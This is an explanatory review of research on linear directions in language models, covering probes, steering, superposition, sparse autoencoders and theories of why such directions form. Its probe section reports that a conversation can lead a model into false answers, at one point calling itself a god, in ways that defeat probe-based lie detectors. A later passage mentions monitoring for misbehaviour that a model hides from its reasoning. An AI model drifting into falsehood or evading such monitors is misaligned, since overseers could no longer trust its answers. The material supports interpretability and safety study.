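The similarity between two vectors' directions did not reliably predict whether they had similar effects. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of four types of cue had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, far higher than random directions have. But a vector from one dataset also worked on other datasets, even though it was not aligned with their vectors. The vectors for Qwen were moderately aligned across datasets but mostly had no effect.

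A direction's meaning can also change during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". For a set of questions, they calculated

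margin = sum of (probe score of the correct answer − probe score of the false answer)

The margin is positive when the probe generally scores correct answers as more factual than false ones, and negative when it generally does the opposite.

At first, the probe separated the answers cleanly. Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few questions with reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for science questions unrelated to the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed.

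The probe might have learned only to recognise the answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instructions, so that it had to identify factual answers in both cases. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

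The new probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. But for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin reversed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin moved back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A science fiction story in the context had a much smaller effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

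The model's own answers changed as well. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% without the conversation to 36% after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction may therefore consistently encode which answer fits the role the model is playing. In an ordinary conversation, that answer is also the factual one, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations can't distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

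They recorded the hidden states after the model had received an answer, so these probes don't show whether the direction affects which answer the model chooses. In a separate test, they steered the model before it answered, and in some cases the same vector had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They studied only a few conversations, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. But a lie detector built from such a probe could fail in conversations where someone has persuaded the model to say false things.

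Further training can also move a direction. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In each model, Nabi found the direction separating reasoning from recall in two ways, using differences between averages and using probes. The cosine between the old and new directions, averaged over the layers, was 0.453 for the first method and 0.445 for the second, an angle of about 63 degrees.

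Many different directions can separate 400 examples in a space with 1,024 dimensions, so two probes could differ even if the hidden states had barely changed. The difference between averages is uniquely determined by the hidden states, and it moved almost as much as the probes did. The hidden states also changed considerably, with an average cosine of about 0.49 between the old and new versions in the last layer.

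After the training, a probe fitted to the new model still had an AUROC of 1.00. The two groups of prompts remained easy to separate, but the direction that best separated them had changed. Some training methods compute a direction once, before reinforcement learning, and use it as a fixed guide throughout. Nabi did not test whether the change in direction makes these methods less effective.

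## How one space holds more features than it has dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another. GPT-3's hidden states have 12,288 dimensions, but a model that predicts ordinary text probably needs many more features than that to cover the people, places, colours and grammatical patterns that appear in it. The model can still give each feature its own direction by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it makes each feature slightly disturb the measurement of the others.

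### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in 12,288 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√12,288, or about 0.009, so they are about half a degree from perpendicular. Among many directions, some pairs will overlap much more. The number of features the space can hold depends on how many directions one can choose before some pair overlaps too much.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard way to estimate this. Let every number in each vector be 1/√d or −1/√d at random. For m such vectors, the probability that any pair has a cosine above μ or below −μ is at most

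m² exp(−dμ²/2)

The table shows how large m can be before this limit reaches one half, for d = 12,288.

| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 1,500 |
| 0.07 | 86.0° | 2.4 million |
| 0.08 | 85.4° | 240 million |
| 0.10 | 84.3° | 15 trillion |

In the first row, choosing directions at random yields fewer than the 12,288 that can be exactly perpendicular. But doubling the allowed cosine from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the number of random directions by about ten billion.

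### Interference

Suppose that the feature directions a₁, a₂ and so on all have length 1, and that a hidden state contains them in amounts z₁, z₂ and so on. Its projection onto the direction of feature i is

zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the amount we want to measure and the rest is interference, as when furriness made a grey creature look somewhat blue.

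When k features are active at strength 1 in random directions, some of these errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Their total is typically about √(k/d). The table gives this total for a model with a million features in 12,288 dimensions. It also shows how many absent features a detector would report if it counted every projection above 0.5 as a present feature, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

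| Features active at once | Typical interference | Absent features reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 40,000 |

The space can therefore hold a million features if each hidden state contains about a hundred of them, but not if each contains a thousand. Superposition depends on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Sparsity seems plausible for language, since a sentence about a blue creature has nothing to do with most people, places or branches of mathematics.

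### Toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn to use superposition when features are sparse enough. Researchers had suggested the idea before, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network. They made up inputs consisting of a list x of features. Each feature was 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter vector h and then recover it:

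h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted by how important each feature was:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and ignored the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two. In larger toy models, the first features to share a dimension formed pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared as the features became rarer still. A version without the step that sets negative numbers to zero never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

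That step can remove small amounts of interference. Suppose five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If b is −0.31 for every feature, the network recovers the following amounts.

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
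| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the network identifies it but underestimates its strength. With features 1 and 3 present, it misses both and outputs feature 2 instead, because feature 2's direction lies between them. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only 2% of inputs, so such mistakes are rare. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, and the network does better by storing only two of the five features accurately.

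Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The researchers deliberately made the features in the toy inputs sparse.

### Storing features and reading them

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if each text contains at most k of m possible features. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is that the hidden state is a sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe whose dot product with the hidden state is close to the feature's true amount.

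As the example of gender and language showed, the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the one that adds it. If blueness is (1, 0) and furriness is (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read them exactly, although the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. To read a feature accurately, a probe must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues prove that the simple picture, in which each feature has one direction and all the directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, follows only if the probes and the directions all have lengths close to 1.

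The number of dimensions depends on how the model reads the features. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Way of reading | Enough dimensions | Dimensions that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The method finds the features by choosing, from all the combinations that would produce the hidden state, the one with the smallest total amount. A single transformer layer can't do this search. Garg and colleagues also prove that the gap remains even if each linear probe gets a bias and a simple activation function, as in a feed-forward layer.

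Their proof shows that, for linear reading, about 11,100 dimensions are enough for a million features with seven active at once and errors below 0.5. Allowing fourteen active features raises this number to about 44,400, while allowing a trillion possible features, still with seven active, raises it only to about 21,900. The number therefore grows much faster with how many features are active at once than with how many there are in total.

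Seven is far below the hundred or so that the table on interference seemed to allow. The number is lower because the proof covers every combination of features, including unlucky ones in which all the errors have the same sign. A model needs to handle only the combinations that occur in text, and training could make features that often appear together overlap less.

The next layer has a limited number of probes, so even if the space holds a million accessible features, the layer can use only some of them or mixtures of them.

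### Searching for directions without labels

Word pairs and linear probes find a direction only for a feature that the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The version in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, works as follows:

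1. The encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with one vector for each dictionary entry and sets negative results to zero.
2. It keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining entries in those amounts.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to bring the sum closer to the original hidden state.

In symbols, with h as the hidden state and b as a learned offset:

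z = topₖ(max(0, W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Instead of fixing k, other versions add a penalty to the loss for using many entries. After training, researchers look at the texts that most strongly activate an entry and try to work out what those texts have in common.

Without the limit on active entries, we would learn little from the dictionary, because any 12,288 independent directions can be combined to give every hidden state in GPT-3. Peng and colleagues explain the effect of the limit with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would describe that scene efficiently, but the person would need a second word that removes the pavement to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" describe all these scenes with no more words, and the limit favours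 separate directions in a dictionary for the same reason.

The best-known result came in May 2024, when Anthropic used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. It found features for subjects from immunology to coding errors, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). For 24 hours, the public could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version that mentioned the bridge in every answer because Anthropic had added the bridge's vector to the hidden state at every token. This steering test showed that the method could find directions that affect a large commercial model's behavior. Earlier work had mostly used much smaller models.

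Peng and colleagues have since published colour features from Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a text or an image into a single vector. They gave the model web colour codes and chose eight dictionary entries that responded to colour rather than to patterns in the codes. The texts and paintings that activated each entry most strongly also matched its colour. The dictionary was trained on texts, without any paintings, so its entries represent colour itself as well as colour words.

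They chose these entries by inspection and show only the strongest examples, so we don't know how often an entry misses its colour or responds to something else. Each vector represents a whole text, so these entries also don't show whether the vector at "creature" contains blueness.

### Problems with learned dictionaries

There are good reasons to doubt that all the features in a dictionary are real. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random starting values change. If training simply uncovered directions that already existed in the space, we would expect it to find the same ones each time.

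Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. Suppose that a model represents a cat as pet + cat and a dog as pet + dog. A dictionary with three entries can store the three directions separately and use two of them for each animal. A dictionary with two entries can store pet + cat and pet + dog, and use only one for each animal. It rebuilds both animals perfectly but has no entry that is active for all pets. Researchers call it absorption when a dictionary has an entry for the broad feature, but that entry is inactive for some examples because narrower entries represent the feature instead. For example, an entry for blue could be inactive for navy, so a researcher who relied on it to find blue things would miss navy ones.

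The sum of dictionary entries also leaves an unexplained remainder. Researchers can measure how much it matters by replacing a hidden state with the dictionary's version and letting the model continue. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best dictionaries of the time, made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people missed this because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on a linear scale as one from 4.5 to 5.0, though it is much worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the main point in a reply but noted that it is hard to convert a loss into computing power.

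Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't explain how features affect one another. If a later layer reads a direction that has a cosine of 0.05 with blueness, blueness will affect the result a little, whether or not that connection serves a purpose. A million features feeding into a million others would have a trillion such connections, most of them accidental. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the accidental ones interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, as opposed to its answer to one prompt.

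### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that one should expect unstable and splitting entries from dictionaries that are too small, even if a model has a single true set of features. They call the features in this set atomic features.

The first theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that every vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. It also assumes that no direction is too close to a combination of a few others, and that the texts cover every combination of K features in enough different amounts. Under these assumptions, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary, however large, can describe all the vectors with fewer than K entries at a time, and a smaller dictionary can describe them all only by using at least 2K entries for some. They point out that such a strong conclusion could also count against the linear representation hypothesis,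 given how much real dictionaries vary.

The second theorem deals with that variation. A dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features still approximately recovers the most common ones, and a larger one also recovers some rarer ones. This holds if the limit on active entries is right and no two features always occur together. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², for example, quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles the number of features it is sure to find. In simulations with known features, the autoencoders found many more than the theorem guarantees. A further theorem covers broad and narrow features, such as pets and cats.

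Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on about 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many entries in smaller dictionaries also appear in larger ones. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary.

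The second is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the share that matched was usually near zero and never above 15%.

The third prediction is that broad features lost to splitting return in large enough dictionaries. In the Gemini model, one dictionary entry detected words starting with "a" better than any other. The table shows what share of the words with each two-letter beginning activated that entry.

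| Dictionary entries | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium dictionary had separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which included some of the general direction for "a". The largest dictionary had both the general entry and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries per text as the largest, so the limit on active entries may be the main cause of splitting.

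Some entries that seem to mix unrelated things also split up in larger dictionaries. In the dictionary with 4,096 entries, one responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate entry for each.

These results make it harder to dismiss dictionary entries as accidents of training, because unrelated directions in spaces with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and about 30% of the smaller dictionaries' entries had no consistent match. Repeated topics in the texts could also produce stable entries even if no single complete set of atomic features exists. The tests therefore support the claim that many directions are shared more strongly than they support the first theorem's assumptions. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory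 next on the residual stream of language models.

### Neurons and the state of practice

Some researchers doubt that a dictionary is necessary. A neuron is one entry of the longer list inside a feed-forward layer, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as an explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the things only seem unrelated, mostly because people have misread the neurons. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it simply detects V shapes.

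In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

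Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream would still need superposition. Each hidden state in GPT-2 XL has only 1,600 dimensions, and each neuron writes to the residual stream along its own direction. If 70% of the neurons have one clear meaning, about 215,000 of them share those dimensions. Unless most of them duplicate one another, their directions must overlap. Neurons with one clear meaning would give researchers another way to find directions, without training a dictionary.

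A follow-up from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, gives some evidence that neurons are sparse in practice. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in models that use only part of their feed-forward layers for each token.

A complete account of a model is no longer the main goal of two of the largest research groups. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help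 safety within 18 months. Its new priorities include detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the cause. A monitor for one kind of misbehaviour may need only a few reliable directions, even if most of the dictionary remains unexplained.

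## Why training produces linear directions

Superposition explains how a model can fit many directions into one space, but not why it would represent features as directions. Training rewards only accurate predictions of the next token. The main explanation starts from the model's last step, which converts the dot products of the final hidden state with the output vectors into log probabilities. A word that always changes the predictions in the same way must therefore also change the final hidden state in the same way.

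### From log probabilities to a fixed vector

In their work on the causal inner product, Park and colleagues compared two tokens, y and y′, using the log of the ratio of their probabilities. This equals the dot product of the final hidden state with u(y) − u(y′), the difference between the tokens' output vectors. The same formula can compare two contexts.

Let Δ be the difference between the final hidden states after "the blue creature" and "the creature". Adding "blue" to the text changes the log ratio of the two tokens by

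change in log [P(y) / P(y′)] = Δ · (u(y) − u(y′))

Suppose that "blue" changes every such ratio by the same factor after "car" as after "creature". Then the shifts for "car" and "creature" have the same dot product with every difference between output vectors. If those differences span the whole space, the two shifts must be the same vector. Otherwise, they can differ only in directions that have no effect on the next token.

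For example, suppose the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "swam", (0, 1, 0) for "shone" and (0, 0, 0) for "the". If "blue" doubles the probability of "shone" relative to "the" and leaves the probability of "swam" relative to "the" unchanged, the first two numbers of the shift must be 0 and log 2 (about 0.69), while the third can be anything.

The premise is plausible for "blue car" and "blue creature" but fails for "blue mood". In "her blue mood", "blue" means sad, so it makes words about tears and sadness more likely. In "her blue car", it has no effect on the probability of those words and may make words about paint slightly more likely. The ratios change by different factors, so the shifts must differ. The argument therefore implies a shared vector only for nouns where adding "blue" has a similar effect on the next word.

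It also covers only the final hidden state. "Was" is a likely next word after both "the car" and "the blue car", so adding "blue" may shift that state only slightly, even if the model has to use the colour a few words later.

### Co-occurrence counts and word vectors

Researchers first developed this kind of argument for word vectors. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) analysed a popular version of word2vec's skip-gram method. For every real pair of nearby words, this version draws k random pairs and trains the network to tell real pairs from random ones. Each word has one vector, w, for when it is the centre word and another, c, for when it is a neighbour. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)).

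If a certain pair turns up r times as a real pair and f times as a random one, the best estimate is r / (r + f), which requires exp(w · c) = r / f. Random pairs turn up in proportion to k and to the frequencies of the two words, so the best dot product is

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" gives

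(queen − king) · c = log [P(c | queen) / P(c | king)]

Suppose "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", and ten times as common near "woman" as near "man". If the ratios match in this way for every neighbouring word, and those words' vectors span the space, then queen − king equals woman − man.

Levy and Goldberg assume that the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Real word vectors have far too few. When they trained vectors with 100 to 1,000 dimensions on Wikipedia, the training objective was 6% to 39% away from its best possible value. Word pairs that never occur together are also a problem, because their PMI is minus infinity.

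Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, objected that such errors can be larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why analogies work. They instead assumed a simple process that generates text. A vector for the current topic drifts slowly at random, and each word appears with a probability proportional to exp(topic · word). They also assumed that the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Up to small errors, the probabilities of a word and of a neighbouring pair are then

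log P(w) = ‖w‖² / 2d − log Z

log P(w, w′) = ‖w + w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Since ‖w + w′‖² equals ‖w‖² + ‖w′‖² + 2 w · w′, subtracting the two single-word terms from the second line gives PMI(w, w′) = (w · w′) / d.

This result holds for vectors with few dimensions, which helps to explain why analogies work despite the errors. Each neighbouring word gives one equation for queen − king. Tens of thousands of equations determine a few hundred numbers, so unrelated errors mostly average out. The word vectors that Arora and colleagues trained were spread fairly evenly, as the theory requires. Many transformers don't meet this requirement, since the average cosine between their token embeddings is clearly positive.

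### Softmax and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) extended the explanation to next-token prediction. In its theory, each token stands for one complete combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but not its gender, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

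The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues is about output vectors. Suppose that the odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every pair, such as "queen" and "king", in every context that leaves gender open. Then queen − king and woman − man are parallel, apart from any components that don't affect the odds in these contexts. The condition holds if the concepts are independent in the training text. Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language, where the odds of "queen" against "king" needn't match those of "actress" against "actor".

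Their second explanation doesn't require the odds to match. When the context shows that the next word is female, the male word should have a probability near zero. Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Because softmax never gives exactly zero, gradient descent can keep widening the gap between the two words' scores by lengthening the difference between their output vectors. For every pair of words, the updates are combinations of the same context vectors, so all the differences grow in the same direction.

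Suppose the differences for two pairs start as (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. If training adds (10, 0) to both, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The random starting values are still there, but they now have little effect on the directions.

The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept, a loss made only of exponentials, and context vectors that stay fixed. As training continues indefinitely, the cosine between the difference vectors of any two pairs approaches 1. In a further theorem, the context vectors can change too. If all the vectors start perpendicular to each other and equally long, the concept's direction among the context vectors also lines up with its direction among the output vectors.

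In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, differences for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. The probabilities did not satisfy the strict condition on odds, so these results support the second explanation. In LLaMA-2, the difference between the vectors for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was more similar to the difference between French and Spanish output vectors than to the output vector differences for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. Few next words in real text have a probability of exactly zero, and training ends long before the limit, so the theorems don't predict how parallel the differences in a particular model should be.

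### What next-token prediction determines

Jiang and colleagues' theory starts from a list of concepts, whereas Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from the training text and ask which concepts a model would extract from it. They make a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, enter 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and then subtract each column's average. Building on an earlier proof, they argue that a well-trained model's output vectors and context vectors follow the singular value decomposition of this table, although the model never constructs the table.

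The first singular direction separated plants from animals in a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that hunts in groups is", each completed with the name of an animal or a plant. The second separated mammals from most other animals. Directions with larger singular values explain more of the table, and the theory predicts that a model learns them earlier.

These singular directions don't always match human concepts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that meaning lies more in combinations of positive and negative values along several of them. In their example, the sign along one direction picks out animals, the signs along two pick out mammals, and the signs along three pick out felines. This is a weaker kind of linear structure than one direction for each attribute.

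The analysis assumes that training can set every context vector freely, ignoring any limits the transformer imposes. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, but large language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions. The result about the order of learning uses squared error instead of the usual loss.

A more basic difficulty is that long contexts hardly ever repeat. If each context occurs once, its column contains a single 1, and two contexts with similar meanings may have different next words. A theory based only on next words then predicts that contexts with different next words end up equally far apart, whatever they mean.

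*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with an artificial language of colours and shapes. Each of 800 inputs combined a unique number with a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels showed that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. But early in training, the transformers' vectors clustered by shared colour and shape. This clustering later faded, and the largest model moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts.

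Shared next words are therefore only one possible source of such structure. A network also reuses what it has learned about "dark red" whenever that token appears in the input. Large language models usually see each text only a few times, so their training may end before the structure fades. The experiment used very small models, so it can't show whether this happens in large ones.

Another group of results asks whether good predictions leave a model any choice in how it represents concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove that, under certain conditions, the final hidden state for a text x is approximately

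h(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

Here log p(c | x) is a list with the log probability of every combination of concepts given the text, and A and b are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector. Probabilities of independent facts multiply, so their logarithms add:

log p(blue, creature | x) = log p(blue | x) + log p(creature | x)

Stronger evidence that something is blue therefore adds the same vector whether the thing is a creature or a car, as long as its colour and its kind are independent given the text.

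The proof requires that the model has learned the true probabilities, that its output vectors span the space, and that the text and the next token together make every concept almost certain. The last condition is demanding because a text like "She bought a car" doesn't specify the car's colour, and the next word usually won't either. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues allow several combinations of concepts to produce the same text.

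*All or None* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them, so these properties are not accidents of one set of weights. They include parallel differences between vectors, but not particular angles.

### Symmetry in language statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement of certain words from a pattern in how often they occur together. For two years or two places i and j, they assume

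P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

so the years 1920 and 1930 should be linked as strongly as 1950 and 1960. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both years by the same amount changes nothing except the frequencies of the individual words. It fits the counts from Wikipedia well.

Word vectors approximately follow the largest components of the PMI table. When the PMI of two words depends only on how far apart they are in time or space, those components are waves along the timeline or across the map, and the largest components have the longest wavelengths. Months repeat, so their vectors form a circle. A linear probe can add up waves of different lengths to approximate a straight line, which explains why it can read years, latitudes and longitudes from a model's vectors.

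The theory also predicts that the squared error of a probe using the r largest components should fall at least as fast as 1/r for years and 1/√r for places on a map. Halving the upper bound on the error therefore takes twice as many components for years and four times as many for places. The errors for years in vectors trained on Wikipedia followed the prediction.

A similar argument applies to yes-or-no attributes such as gender, which don't lie on a continuum. According to Karkada and colleagues, Korchinski and others showed in 2025 that analogies form parallelograms when a few weakly correlated attributes determine which words occur together.

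The structure also remains when the data that seems most relevant is removed. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table and computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still appeared in the right order (the test left out "May", which has other meanings). Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few such seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

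They explain mathematically that the seasonal component gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries of the table. In 2020, Chiang and others found that analogies also still worked after they removed all sentences containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". A direction for blueness could likewise depend on hundreds of words that occur near blue things, rather than on any single pair.

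The proofs apply to word vectors, which are the same in every context. The hidden states of large language models show similar arrangements of months, years and US states. But the theory doesn't cover how a model adapts a word to its context, such as by adding blueness to "creature" or by making "May" more like the other months when it clearly refers to the month.

### Components that read linearly

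Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear directions to the transformer's design rather than its training data. Attention heads and the unembedding read hidden states through fixed matrices, so a component that detects blueness in every context must use the same weights each time. Their theorem states that the information it reads must then lie in the same subspace in every context.

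The theorem assumes, however, that a linear component can read the feature, which is much of what it is meant to explain. Also, a component can read a feature along one fixed direction even if the feature doesn't always add the same vector. Suppose that "blue" adds (1, 0) to "car" and (1, 5) to "creature". A component that reads only the first coordinate gets 1 from both vectors, although they point in quite different directions.

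To test whether linear reading matters, Saurez and colleagues replaced a small transformer's unembedding with a non-linear network and trained the model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs with other random starting values, the hidden states developed a regular wave-like structure and the linear probe succeeded. A non-linear output layer therefore allows linear structure but doesn't require it.

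This counts against Jiang and colleagues' claim that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. It is less of a problem for their proofs, which, like the log-probability argument, assume that the scores are dot products. The two explanations therefore overlap. The linear output layer ties log probabilities to directions, and the statistics of the text determine which words share a direction.

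Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word such as "France" supplies the direction for its own concept. In Llama-3-8B, they compared such words with indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", in four areas, including countries and emotions. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, the words' vectors were on average closer to those of matching descriptions than to those of other descriptions. One would also expect this from the statistical theories, since "France" and its descriptions appear in similar texts.

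### Facts that one linear map can decode

If these explanations are right, linear structure should be common but not universal, because real text satisfies their conditions only to some extent. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit. For each relation they looked for one matrix W and one vector b such that

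o ≈ W s + b

where s is a middle-layer hidden state at the end of the subject's name, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". They didn't train W on the answers. Instead, they calculated how small changes in s affect o for eight example subjects, averaged the results, and scaled up the average because it underestimated the effect.

If the formula holds for the colours of fruit, the score of "yellow" is

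u(yellow) · (W s + b) = (Wᵀ u(yellow)) · s + constant

so there is a fixed direction, Wᵀ u(yellow), along which the model reads how yellow the subject is. Each possible answer has its own direction, and a single matrix produces them all.

In 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the answers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for most subjects. Adding a fixed vector to s without multiplying by a matrix did much worse, as did applying the map to the subject's token embedding. The latter result suggests that the early layers first have to add facts to the subject's vector. For some relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, the model answered correctly but the map did not.

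*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested relations with a method that avoids this approximation of W. It found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a relation has no linear map.

### Frequent and rare pairs

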